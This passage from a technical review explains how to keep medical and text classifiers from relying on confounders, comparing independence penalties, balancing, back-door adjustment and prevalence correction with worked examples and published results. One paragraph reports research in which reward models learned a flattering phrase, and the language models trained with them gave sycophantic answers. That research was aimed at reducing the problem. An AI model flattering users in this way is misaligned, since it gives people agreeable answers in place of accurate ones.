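In the invented archive of 1,000 patients, a model that made no errors would predict pneumonia in 52% of portable scans and 28% of fixed ones, which violates marginal independence from the scanner. To satisfy that constraint, the model would have to ignore the disease altogether or compensate for the scanner by missing ill patients with portable scans or flagging healthy ones with fixed scans. A badly chosen penalty can therefore make a model more dependent on the scanner.

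The flawless model satisfies the conditional and sufficiency constraints, but real models make mistakes. The sign rule from the worked example looks only at a hazy patch, found in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. These rates are the same with either scanner, so the rule satisfies the conditional constraint. In the archive, it would find the patch in 51% of portable scans and 37% of fixed ones, which violates the marginal constraint. It also violates sufficiency, because a patient with a patch has an 81% chance of pneumonia after a portable scan and 61% after a fixed one. A penalty for either violation would make the model rely less on the patch, even though the scanner has no effect on the patch.

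### Deriving the constraint from the graph

To choose between the constraints, we need to define what it means for a model not to rely on the confounder Z. Veitch and colleagues define this as counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. For example, it could be the X-ray we would have seen if the same patient had been scanned on the other machine. A counterfactually invariant model f gives both versions of the input the same output, so f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) whichever two values of Z we compare.

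Hospitals rarely have both images, so they usually can't check counterfactual invariance directly. But the causal graph implies independences that every counterfactually invariant model must satisfy, and they can check those in ordinary data. Let C be the part of the input that Z does not affect, such as the hazy patch. A counterfactually invariant model depends only on C, so if C is independent of Z, the model's output must be too.

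One path between C and Z runs through the input, C → X ← Z, and the collider X blocks it. The other path runs through the label, and whether it is blocked depends on the direction of its arrows.

**The features cause the label (C → Y).** For example, the label might be whether the radiologist's report mentions pneumonia, which depends partly on the patch. Suppose one department uses portable machines and has cautious radiologists who mention pneumonia readily. The department (S) is then a common cause of the label and the scanner (Z), which gives the path C → Y ← S → Z. The label is a collider on this path, so C and Z are independent, and the model should be trained to satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z.

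Conditioning on the label would open the path between patch and scanner, making them dependent. Among reports that mention pneumonia, one whose image has no patch probably came from the cautious department, so the scan was probably portable. The conditional penalty would therefore be positive even for a model that uses only the patch.

If the label causes the confounder, the path is C → Y → Z, which is open until we condition on Y. Under selection, the path is C → Y → inclusion ← Z. The sample conditions on inclusion, which opens the path at that collider, but conditioning on Y blocks it. In both cases the right constraint is f(X) ⊥ Z given Y. If the confounder causes the label, the path is C → Y ← Z, so the marginal constraint f(X) ⊥ Z holds, as it does with a common cause.

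**The label causes the features (Y → C).** Suppose the label is the disease itself. The arrow from Y to C points away from Y, so Y can't be a collider on any path that includes this arrow. The path between C and Z is C ← Y ← S → Z if Y and Z have a common cause S, C ← Y → Z if Y causes Z, C ← Y ← Z if Z causes Y, and C ← Y → inclusion ← Z under selection. Conditioning on Y blocks all four paths. Kaur and colleagues derive this for every link except Z → Y, which they exclude, but the same reasoning covers that case.

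The right constraint therefore depends on two questions, the direction between features and label and the link between label and confounder.

| Link between Y and Z | Features cause the label | Label causes the features |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | f(X) ⊥ Z | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Y causes Z | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Selection | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Z causes Y | f(X) ⊥ Z | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

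In diagnosis from images, the disease usually shapes the image, so one can choose the conditional constraint without knowing how disease and scanner are linked. The link still affects how much useful information the constraint removes. In the worked example, the constraint excludes the scanner rule and leaves the sign rule, which lowers accuracy at the training site by ten points. That loss is reasonable if a common cause links disease and scanner and its effects can reverse, but it brings no benefit if the scanner causes the disease and only the share of portable scans changes.

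Requiring counterfactual invariance can reduce accuracy even when disease and scanner are unrelated. The model's output must not change with the scanner, so the model can't give less weight to a patch that may be an artefact of the portable machine.

### What the theorems guarantee

Veitch and colleagues prove three of these results for counterfactually invariant models:

- If the label causes the features, f(X) ⊥ Z given Y.
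- If the features cause the label, and Y and Z may share a hidden cause but there is no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the features cause the label, and there may be selection but no hidden common cause, f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, provided that the association is purely spurious.

An association is purely spurious if Y ⊥ X given C and Z, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label Y once C and the confounder Z are known. This condition excludes cases where Z also affects Y through the input. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that readers find more helpful. Y is then a collider between that part of the text and C, and conditioning on Y opens a path between them.

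A model can satisfy the right independence without being counterfactually invariant, because independence concerns distributions and counterfactual invariance concerns each individual input. For example, a model could change its output for many patients when the scanner changes, as long as the changes cancel out within each group. The check can also fail if the training data lack some values of Z, or if Z and X have a common cause that the graph omits.

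Another theorem concerns new sites. It assumes that both sites have the same causal graph and the same P(Y), and that they differ only in the distribution of the hidden common cause or in the rule for selection. The counterfactually invariant model with the lowest error at the training site then also has the lowest error of all such models at the new site. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy, under any of three conditions:

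- The label causes the features.
- The features cause the label, there is no hidden common cause, and the association is purely spurious.
- The features cause the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the features and the common cause have separate, additive effects on the label.

The last condition requires additivity because without it, the common cause could change how the features affect the label. The relationship the model learned would then be wrong at the new site.

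P(Y) must stay the same because label shift changes the best way to use even a stable feature. A patient with a hazy patch has an 80% chance of being ill when half of all patients are ill, but only a 31% chance when 10% are. In the second case, calling everyone healthy makes fewer errors than diagnosing illness from the patch.

The theorem compares counterfactually invariant models only with each other. Veitch and colleagues show that such a model need not have the best worst-case performance, because it ignores features that both Y and Z affect, even if those features are useful at every site. It does have the best worst-case performance if the association is also purely spurious and no value of the confounder completely determines the label.

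These guarantees cover common causes and selection, where the link between Y and Z is spurious. Kaur and colleagues add the case where Y causes Z, the only one they call "causal". They study models whose expected error is the same at every site when P(Z | Y) changes but P(Y | C) does not. Such a model must satisfy every independence that C satisfies in the graph. They argue that a model that violates one of these independences must depend on Z as well as C, so some change in P(Z | Y) will change its error.

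Since different links imply different independences, they conclude that no single constraint works for all of them, even with only one confounder. An algorithm with a fixed constraint will therefore fail on some data sets. This result applies to their main graph, in which the features cause the label. In the anti-causal version in their appendix, every link implies independence given Y, so the result does not rule out a single constraint for ordinary diagnostic tasks.

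If the sites also differ in C, for example because one hospital sees more severe pneumonia than another, the site creates an additional path between C and Z. Kaur and colleagues block this path by conditioning on the site too, so the conditional constraint becomes f(X) ⊥ Z given Y and E.

### When the data include only the site

DANN, IRM and similar methods can be trained without knowing the confounder, because they use only the site. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) ask when the site is enough to find the part of the input that the confounder does not affect. They assume that the confounder does not cause the label, that the two share a hidden cause, and that sites differ only in the distribution of that cause. They prove that only three families of causal graphs fit these assumptions, each with its own constraint.

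The anti-causal example is a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. It ran in 11 clinics in Thailand that differed in lighting, cameras and the use of eye drops. Staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would link lighting to disease. The path from the site to the features is E → S → Y → C. Conditioning on the disease blocks this path, so the right constraint is φ(X) ⊥ E given Y.

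When a model predicts how many readers will find a review helpful, the features C cause the label Y, and a hidden cause S also affects Y directly. The label is a collider on the path E → S → Y ← C and blocks it, so the right constraint is φ(X) ⊥ E. If S instead affects the label only through the label's causes in the input, the path is E → S → C → Y, and conditioning on C blocks it. The right constraint is then sufficiency, Y ⊥ E given φ(X). Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting a disease from many medical tests, some of which reflect its causes and some its effects.

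The constraints for E and Z can look the same, but they are not interchangeable. Veitch and colleagues point out that if the confounder is a review's score and the site is the website it came from, a model that does not depend on the score may still depend on the website. A site penalty is also weak when the sites are similar. Suppose a colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases at one training site and 80% at another. Given the label, a model that uses only colour behaves almost the same at both sites, so the conditional site penalty is small, whereas a penalty on colour itself would be large.

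### The case for and against IRM in anti-causal tasks

IRM requires a single predictor that is the best possible at every site. Wang and Veitch find that in anti-causal tasks such a predictor usually does not exist, because P(Y) can differ between sites. IRM would therefore treat the hazy patch as unstable, even though P(patch | Y) is the same at every site.

The argument for IRM is that this problem has a simple solution. Wang and Veitch multiply each case's loss by P₀(Y)/P_E(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution of labels. After this reweighting, all sites have the same prevalence, and any representation that satisfies the conditional constraint also satisfies IRM's requirement. They call this version generalised IRM. They also say that IRM users often balance the labels between sites without mentioning it, which changes the method's causal assumption.

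They tested both versions on artificial data with two binary features and a binary label. The stable feature agreed with the label in 75% of cases at every site. The unstable one agreed in 80% to 95% of cases at four training sites, but only 10% at the test site. When the label caused both features and its prevalence varied between training sites, ordinary IRM learned to predict the positive label only if both features were positive. Calculated from the numbers they report, this rule's accuracy at the test site is 42.5%. Generalised IRM learned to follow the stable feature and reached the optimal 75%.

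They then reversed one arrow, so that the stable feature caused the label and differences in that feature caused the differences in prevalence. Now ordinary IRM found the optimal rule, while generalised IRM gave the same output for every input, because reweighting by label made the probability of the label given the stable feature vary between sites when it had been the same at all of them. When prevalence does not differ between sites, the data fit either direction of the arrow, and the two versions of IRM give the same result. This explains why IRM can work on coloured handwritten digits, its standard demonstration, even though Wang and Veitch consider that task anti-causal.

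Even with the right representation, the error at a new site can change with prevalence. In the anti-causal case, the expected error at a new site E′ is

E_E[ P_E′(Y)/P_E(Y) · loss ],

so it stays close to the training error if the prevalence does. When a hidden cause directly affects the label and the features also cause the label, Wang and Veitch can give no such guarantee without further assumptions.

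Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its inputs, avoids the choice of constraint. A model trained to give the same representation to every version of an image that the confounder might have caused would be counterfactually invariant under any graph. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph produces some of these versions. But in practice nobody can list all the relevant changes, and some alter the label, as when recolouring a bird makes it a different species.

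### Tests of matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of clothing, using the language model BERT to predict the review score. For each review they drew a random binary Z and marked common words such as "the" to show its value. They chose the data so that Z and the score agreed in 30% of cases. The score causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. After training, they switched the marks in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The rate fell to 1.4% with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the model less sensitive to the marks, but much less accurate.

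They repeated the test with sentiment as the confounder, swapping positive and negative adjectives. In an anti-causal task, predicting whether a product was in the clothing category, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap. In a task where the text caused the label, predicting helpfulness, only the marginal penalty helped. They created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by setting different helpful-vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. They describe this as confounding, though strictly it makes sentiment a cause of the label, and the marginal constraint is right either way.

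In both tasks, the matching penalty gave the best accuracy when the association changed, but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

Kaur and colleagues built the algorithm CACM (causally adaptive constraint minimisation). The user states how each confounder is linked to the label, and the algorithm derives the constraint and applies it as an MMD penalty. They tested four constraints on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. The category influenced the lighting, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.95 at the training sites and none at the test site. The sites also contained different toys, so the full constraint had to include both label and site.

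| Constraint | Accuracy at the test site |
|---|---|
| f(X) ⊥ Z | 72.7% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given E | 76.2% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | 79.7% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given Y and E (correct) | 85.4% |

Ordinary training reached 65.5%, so even the wrong constraints helped here, though they were riskier than the correct one. When Kaur and colleagues increased the penalty weight, accuracy fell below 40% under the constraint conditional on E alone but hardly changed under the correct one.

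In coloured MNIST, models classify handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases at the training sites and 10% at the test site. CACM reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for IRM and 30.9% for ordinary training. The best possible accuracy was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. C-MMD also conditions on the label, but it reached only 29.4%. It used the site instead of the colour, and the training sites differed little in how often colour agreed with the label. When the digits' rotation varied independently of the label instead, all methods scored between 60.6% and 62.5%.

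CACM benefited from two things that a hospital might lack. It used the recorded colour of each training image, which the other methods did not have on this task. Kaur and colleagues also chose settings for all methods on a validation set that resembled the test site, which is impossible if the new site is unseen.

Comparisons that give every method the same information better isolate the effect of the constraint. When Kaur and colleagues also defined the sites by the confounder for the other methods in synthetic data, CACM still reached 89.3%, against 75.0% for the best of them. On Waterbirds, where all methods also knew the background, CACM reached 84.5% in the worst group, DANN 78.5%, C-MMD 77.0% and CDANN 69.9%. CACM and C-MMD aim for the same independence there, so the 7.5-point gap between them must come from how they implement it. DANN did slightly better than C-MMD despite using the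 mismatched marginal constraint. The right constraint therefore explains only part of CACM's success.

More recent tests are also mixed. Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the penalties to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. In one data set, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. They then trained language models with these reward models and drew 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic for 92.67% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

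Wang and colleagues derive the marginal constraint from a graph in which the confounder influences people's preferences. But in the data set they built, the preference determined where the phrase appeared, so the label caused the confounder. The path rules therefore correctly predict that the conditional penalty works better on this data set.

Another test used reviews selected so that all the positive ones mentioned a certain concept, such as food. Under selection, the conditional penalty should again be better, and it left less bias than the marginal penalty for eight of nine concepts. On film reviews, however, its accuracy was only 55% to 69%, compared with 85% to 90% for the marginal penalty and 70% to 78% for ordinary training. In a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, where the link was not experimentally controlled, the marginal penalty had the best overall score. Matching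 the penalty to the link thus reduced reliance on the confounder fairly consistently, but did not always preserve accuracy.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested SaCRL, a method that learns which of the three site constraints to apply. On a version of coloured MNIST, it reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training and 21.3% for IRM. CIRCE, a method with the correct conditional constraint, reached only 10.3%, which is what a model would score by following colour alone. Behnam and Wang attribute this to a penalty too weak to overcome the colour cue within their training budget. SaCRL still did worse than guessing between the two labels, and they chose the penalty weight by accuracy at the test site.

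They also used three standard collections of images from different sources, with a pretrained image network that they left unchanged. SaCRL beat ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.4 points on average, while IRM, VREx and CIRCE never beat ordinary training by more than 0.2. When they trained the whole network in one of these tests, SaCRL, IRM and ordinary training all scored about 95%.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) argues that such methods fail to beat ordinary training consistently partly because the structure they assume doesn't match the real one. Behnam and Wang's results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, fit this explanation. They trained on three of the four styles at a time, and each time a statistical test rejected all three constraints. SaCRL could then only select the constraint that came closest to passing, and its selection changed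 with the style they left out.

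## When does balancing the training data solve the problem?

A penalty leaves the training data alone and restricts the model. Balancing changes the data so that the confounder no longer predicts the label, then trains the model in the ordinary way. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define the balanced distribution as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) · P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

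Each case thus gets the weight P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). This is the share its group would have if label and confounder were independent, divided by the share it actually has. In the worked example, 90% of training patients with a portable scan are ill, against 10% of those with a fixed one, which gives these weights:

| Group | Share of training data | Share if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable scan | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
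| Ill, fixed scan | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Healthy, portable scan | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Healthy, fixed scan | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |

The X-rays within each group and the overall shares of ill patients and portable scans stay the same. But before considering the hazy patch, the odds of illness are now 1:1 with either scanner. The patch raises them to 4:1 and its absence lowers them to 1:4, so the best model on the weighted data is the sign rule. Balancing only the labels or only the scanners would change nothing, because each label and each scanner type already makes up half the data.

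### Four ways to break the link

**Subsampling** keeps the same number of cases from each group and discards the rest. The worked example has 1,000 patients, but its smallest groups have only 50 each, so subsampling leaves 200 patients. Upsampling instead repeats cases from the small groups.

**Weighting** keeps every patient, but the results depend heavily on the 100 patients in the two rare groups. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360 patients.

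Making the groups equal in size also changes the prevalence, unless it was already 50%. In the invented archive of 1,000 patients, the smallest group has 140, so subsampling all four groups to that size leaves 560 patients and raises the share with pneumonia from 40% to 50%. Using the weights in the formula instead keeps it at 40%.

Weighting can also fail in large neural networks. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which subsampling the majority reduced errors in the minority group but giving the minority more weight did not. One explanation is that when a network fits every training case, the loss on each case is almost zero, so weighting the cases differently has little effect.

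**Logit adjustment** corrects the model's scores. Sun and colleagues train a network to predict label and confounder together, and subtract the logarithm of each group's training share from its score. For a portable scan without a patch, the original probabilities are 9/13 for "ill, portable" and 4/13 for "healthy, portable". Dividing them by the training shares, 0.45 and 0.05, gives a ratio of 20 to 80, so the chance of illness is 20%, as under the sign rule. They apply the adjustment during training because, if the network learns only the shortcut, correcting its scores afterwards leaves no better feature to predict from.

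**Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over f of max over (y, z) of E[loss(f(X), y) | Y = y, Z = z].

During training, group DRO keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. In the worked example, the scanner rule misclassifies every ill patient with a fixed scan and every healthy patient with a portable one, so its worst-group error is 100%. The sign rule's error is 20% in all four groups, so group DRO favours it.

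Group DRO removes the shortcut only if the groups are defined by both the label and the confounder. If the groups are just the two scanners, the scanner rule has an error rate of 10% in each group and the sign rule has an error rate of 20%, so group DRO would keep the shortcut.

### Why the error can stay the same at a new site

The main theoretical argument for balancing comes from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They assume that the label affects the input only through a part C, such as the hazy patch, that the confounder does not affect C, and that C can be recovered from the input. Then P(x | y, z) = P(c | y) · P(x | c, z), and in the balanced data

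Q(y | x) ∝ P(y) · P(c | y) · Σ_z P(x | c, z) · P(z).

The sum does not contain y, so it cancels, and the best prediction depends only on C. The expected error of any such model is

Σ_y P(y) · E[loss(f(C), y) | Y = y],

which does not contain P(Z | Y). The link between disease and scanner can therefore weaken, vanish or reverse without changing the error, as long as P(Y) stays the same. Makar and colleagues prove that the balanced model is also the best of all models whose error is constant in this sense.

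The proof assumes unlimited data. With limited data, weighting gives unstable results, so the method adds an MMD penalty that makes the representation independent of the confounder Z. For diagnosis, the previous section derived independence given the label Y as the right constraint. In the weighted data, however, Y and Z are independent, so C is independent of Z even without conditioning on Y, and the simpler marginal penalty is also right. The marginal penalty would bias the model if applied to the original data.

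Schrouff and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise that was strongly associated with the label. Ordinary training reached 93.7% accuracy on data like the training data. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the noise was unrelated to the label, and to 38.0% in the worst group. Training on balanced data gave 88.0% on the unrelated data and 83.6% in the worst group. A second classifier could recover the noise colour almost perfectly from the representation learned by ordinary training, but no better than chance from the one learned on balanced data.

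*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) starts from the same causal graph but changes the input when the model is used. If the task is to predict occupation from a biography and gender is the shortcut, a language model rewrites the names and pronouns and leaves the rest unchanged. This avoids retraining, but it also depends on being able to separate the label's influence from the confounder's.

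### Back-door adjustment for a classifier

Another approach keeps all the data and includes the confounder as an extra input during training. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, then average over its values when they make a prediction, since they assume that nobody records it for new cases:

adjusted P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z).

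The ordinary P(y | x) uses P(z | x) instead of P(z). The adjustment therefore stops the model from inferring the confounder from the input and using that inference to predict the label.

In the worked example, suppose x records only whether the patch is present. With a patch, the chance of illness is 36/37 after a portable scan and 4/13 after a fixed one. Half the patients had each kind of scan, so the average is 0.64. Without a patch, the chances are 9/13 and 1/37, which average 0.36. The model therefore diagnoses illness only when the patch is present.

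The balanced model gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead. The two methods differ because back-door adjustment keeps the training prevalence for each scanner and averages afterwards. This can change the diagnosis. If 80% of the training patients had a portable scan, the adjusted probability without a patch would be 0.56, so every patient would be diagnosed as ill. The balanced model would give 0.42, so the diagnosis would still depend on the patch.

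A real X-ray also shows which scanner took it. The training data contain no images from a portable scanner that are recorded as coming from a fixed one, so the model has to extrapolate when it computes P(y | x, z) for that combination. Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. When the confounder is available as an input, the model relies less on words that reveal it, and their coefficients stay small. Giving the confounder's input a value of 10 instead of 1 strengthens this effect. But a flexible enough model could still learn the shortcut from the text.

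In causal inference, the same formula gives P(y | do(x)), the probability of y after someone has set x to a chosen value, if Z is not an effect of x and blocks every back-door path from x to y. The formula does not give this probability in diagnosis, because the disease causes the image. Painting a hazy patch onto a random patient's X-ray would leave the chance of illness at 50%, not raise it to 64%. Landeiro and Culotta also make no causal claim, because using a certain word does not put its author in a class.

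Landeiro and Culotta tested the method on three tasks: predicting a Twitter user's city (with gender as the confounder), a film review's sentiment (with genre as the confounder), and a Canadian politician's party (with membership of the governing party as the confounder). In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% to 81%. In a follow-up, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), they found confounders for which the adjustment reduced accuracy.

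### Which links suit balancing

If the label causes the features, balancing a given training set produces the same model whether the link between the label and the confounder is causal or spurious. Whether that model is a good choice depends on what changes at the new site.

**Selection** is the most favourable case for balancing. Weighting the invented archive recreates the exact distribution of the larger group it was selected from, because pneumonia is as common in the archive as in that group, and so are portable scans.

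When **a hidden common cause** links the label and the confounder, balancing is suitable if the link may weaken a lot or reverse. Suppose that half the patients at a new site have portable scans, and that the share who are ill is q among those patients and 1 − q among the rest. The sign rule is the most accurate rule possible when q is between 20% and 80%, because the patch is then stronger evidence than the scanner. If q stays at 90%, balancing lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. If q will either stay at 90% or reverse to 10%, the scanner rule is more accurate on average only when the chance of it staying at 90% is above 87.5%.

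**If the label causes the confounder,** balancing protects against a new policy for choosing scanners, which changes P(Z | Y). Makar and colleagues exclude causal links from their setting, but the derivation above holds without that restriction. If only the prevalence of the disease changes, balancing lowers accuracy and has no benefit, as in the worked example.

If the confounder causes the label through a stable mechanism, balancing discards useful information. A melanoma model trained on age-balanced data would give a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old the same risk if their lesions looked the same apart from the effects of age on the skin. This makes sense only if the relation between age and melanoma differs between sites.

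None of this corrects for a change in P(Y), which often accompanies a new link. When the share of frail patients in the archive falls to 10%, the prevalence of pneumonia falls from 40% to 24%. A balanced model would still give a patient with a hazy patch a 73% chance of pneumonia, although the true figure is now 56%. The odds correction for label shift fixes this because P(C | Y) is stable, but it requires an estimate of the new prevalence.

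### When balancing leaves or creates an association

Balancing makes Y and Z independent overall, but they can still be dependent given the input. Schrouff and colleagues describe three ways this or a related problem can make balancing fail.

**The label and the confounder may jointly influence a feature.** In one test on digits, the noise had one colour if the label, the confounder or both were 1, and another colour if both were 0. Even in balanced data, the second colour therefore appears only when the label is 0. A model that learned this would fail when the colour depended on the confounder alone, and accuracy in the worst group was indeed 0.0%. Adding a conditional penalty improved it considerably.

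**Balancing on one confounder may not be enough if there is a second.** In an experiment that added a green cross whose position was also associated with the label, balancing on the noise alone left accuracy at 64.7% overall and 55.5% in the worst group. A conditional penalty made the results worse. It discouraged the model from using anything associated with the noise, and the suspected effect is that the model then relied entirely on the cross.

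**The features may cause the label.** Suppose the label is whether a radiologist's report mentions pneumonia, and half the X-rays in each of two departments show a patch. One department uses fixed scanners, and its radiologists mention pneumonia only when there is a patch. The other uses portable scanners, and its radiologists mention pneumonia for every X-ray with a patch and half of those without one. Balancing gives less weight to the second department's reports that mention pneumonia. In the weighted data, only 42% of portable scans then show a patch, compared with 63% of fixed ones, although the patch and the scanner were unrelated before balancing.

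A marginal penalty is correct for the original data in this case, but after balancing, it would discourage the model from using the patch. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this on Amazon reviews, where the text causes the helpfulness votes. When they trained on the original data, the marginal penalty made accuracy stable. On balanced data, medium-strength penalties made accuracy less stable, and it was generally lower at similar strengths. Combining balancing with a penalty as a precaution is therefore risky without knowing the causal graph.

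In real data, several of these problems may occur together. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women were blond, but only 7% of the men were. On balanced test data, training with balanced data raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy further, to 72.6%. Using a conditional penalty on the original data reduced it to 14.6%, which they take as a sign of another confounder.

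### Missing groups and unrecorded confounders

Weighting can't balance the data when a group is missing from it. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* describes a voice dataset in which all 62 Canadian participants have Parkinson's disease, so calculating a weight for healthy Canadians would mean dividing by zero. One can either drop the Canadians, which reduced the AUC from 0.787 to 0.726 among participants of similar age, or accept that the model may be recognising the country. Each additional confounder also multiplies the number of groups, so some soon have few or no participants.

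Balancing normally requires a recorded confounder too. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier attempt to avoid this requirement. The method fits a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to data from several sites and infers a hidden variable that stands in for Z. It then pairs each training case with cases that have other labels but a similar balancing score, which is the estimated probability of each label given the hidden variable. A classifier is then trained on these matched batches, where the label and the hidden variable have little association.

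The inference works only if the number of labels times the number of sites exceeds a threshold that grows with the complexity of the hidden variable. With two training sites, adding the method to ordinary training raised accuracy on a ten-label version of coloured MNIST from 14.3% to 69.8%. On the two-label version, accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 37.6%, or to 57.2% when the method was combined with CORAL. Having fewer labels may explain part of the gap.

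### Evidence from clinical notes and other texts

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied provenance shift, where the confounder is the source of a text. Their task was to detect drug abuse in 4,405 clinical notes from two institutions. The share of positive notes was 41.1% among pain patients at the University of Washington and 19.8% among intensive-care patients in the MIMIC database. They attribute this difference mainly to how the notes were sampled, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

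They trained logistic regression on notes with positive shares of 50% and 20%, then varied the ratio between the sources in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare labels. When positive cases shifted towards MIMIC, back-door adjustment ended up 0.02 to 0.04 ahead with simple word indicators and 0.04 to 0.06 ahead with sentence embeddings. When they shifted towards Washington, it scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower.

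This asymmetry is largely to be expected, although Ding and colleagues regard it as an open question. Washington already had the higher share of positive cases in training, so moving more of them there strengthens the existing link and helps a model that uses it. Moving them to MIMIC weakens the link and then reverses it.

Tan and colleagues built DeconDTN-Toolkit on this work. It contains 19 algorithms and six data sets. The confounder is the source in three of the data sets and an attribute such as sex in the other three. The table compares fine-tuned BERT models on the reversed-link test described earlier for ordinary training. It shows accuracy in the worst group, averaged over five runs.

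| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Subsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

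Subsampling and upsampling, the two simplest methods, had the best averages. The next best methods also involve some balancing. LISA trains on mixtures of cases from different sources or with different labels, and DFR retrains only the last layer of the network on balanced data. CDANN aims for the conditional independence that the theory recommends for diagnosis, but on average it did no better than ordinary training. Subsampling and upsampling also consistently helped on the three data sets where the confounders are attributes, and LISA did about as well as subsampling there.

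Group DRO's poor result is weak evidence about the version described above, because Tan and colleagues defined its groups by source alone. In the worked example, groups defined that way favour the shortcut.

They left back-door adjustment out of the main comparison because its designers did not intend it for networks that learn their own representation of the text. In a separate run with default settings, it scored 0.52 on drug abuse, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. It also did worse on two other data sets and better on two. The good results with logistic regression therefore do not carry over to fine-tuned networks.

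The benchmark favours balancing because the link between the label and the confounder reverses completely, which is when ignoring the confounder helps most. P(Y) also stays at one half, so the methods don't need to be adjusted for a new prevalence. Even so, the best worst-group accuracy for predicting death in hospital was 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Lack of data may be one reason, since making the groups equal leaves only about 40% of the training notes.

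## Can a model keep using the confounder if the new site's prevalence is known?

Balancing and independence penalties protect a model by making it ignore the confounder, which discards useful information wherever the confounder still helps to predict the label. A model can instead keep using the confounder and correct for the difference between sites. Nguyen and colleagues call their version of this approach Conditional Prevalence Adjustment (CoPA). It requires the conditional prevalence P(Y | Z) at the new site, for example the share of patients who have pneumonia among those scanned on a portable machine and among those scanned on a fixed one. A hospital can calculate these shares from each patient's diagnosis and scanner type, without any images.

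### Deriving the adjustment

CoPA assumes that P(X | Y, Z) is the same at every site. By Bayes' rule, at any site E,

P(X | Y, Z) = P(Y | X, Z, E) · P(X | Z, E) / P(Y | Z, E).

The left side does not depend on the site, so the right side can't either. Setting it equal at a training site a and a new site b, and rearranging, gives

P_b(Y | X, Z) = P_b(Y | Z) · [P_a(Y | X, Z) / P_a(Y | Z)] · [P_a(X | Z) / P_b(X | Z)].

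The last factor does not depend on Y, so for a given image and scanner it multiplies every label's score by the same number. We can therefore drop it and rescale the scores to sum to 1.

With two labels, the result is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of illness given image and scanner = odds of illness given scanner × P(X | Y = 1, Z) / P(X | Y = 0, Z).

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an image is among ill patients than among healthy ones with the same scanner. This ratio is the same at every site, but the odds of illness given the scanner can differ, so the new hospital has to supply them.

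Nguyen and colleagues write that the ratio P(Y | X, Z) / P(Y | Z) is the same at every site, which is true only up to the factor that we dropped. At the training site in the worked example, 90% of patients with portable scans are ill, and a hazy patch raises the chance of illness to 36/37. The ratio is therefore 1.08 for "ill" and 0.27 for "healthy". At a site where half of the patients with portable scans are ill, the patch raises the chance to 80%, so the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. At both sites, the ratio for "ill" is four times the ratio for "healthy". Multiplying the training ratios by the new prevalence of 50% gives 0.54 and 0.135, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the correct 80% and 20%.

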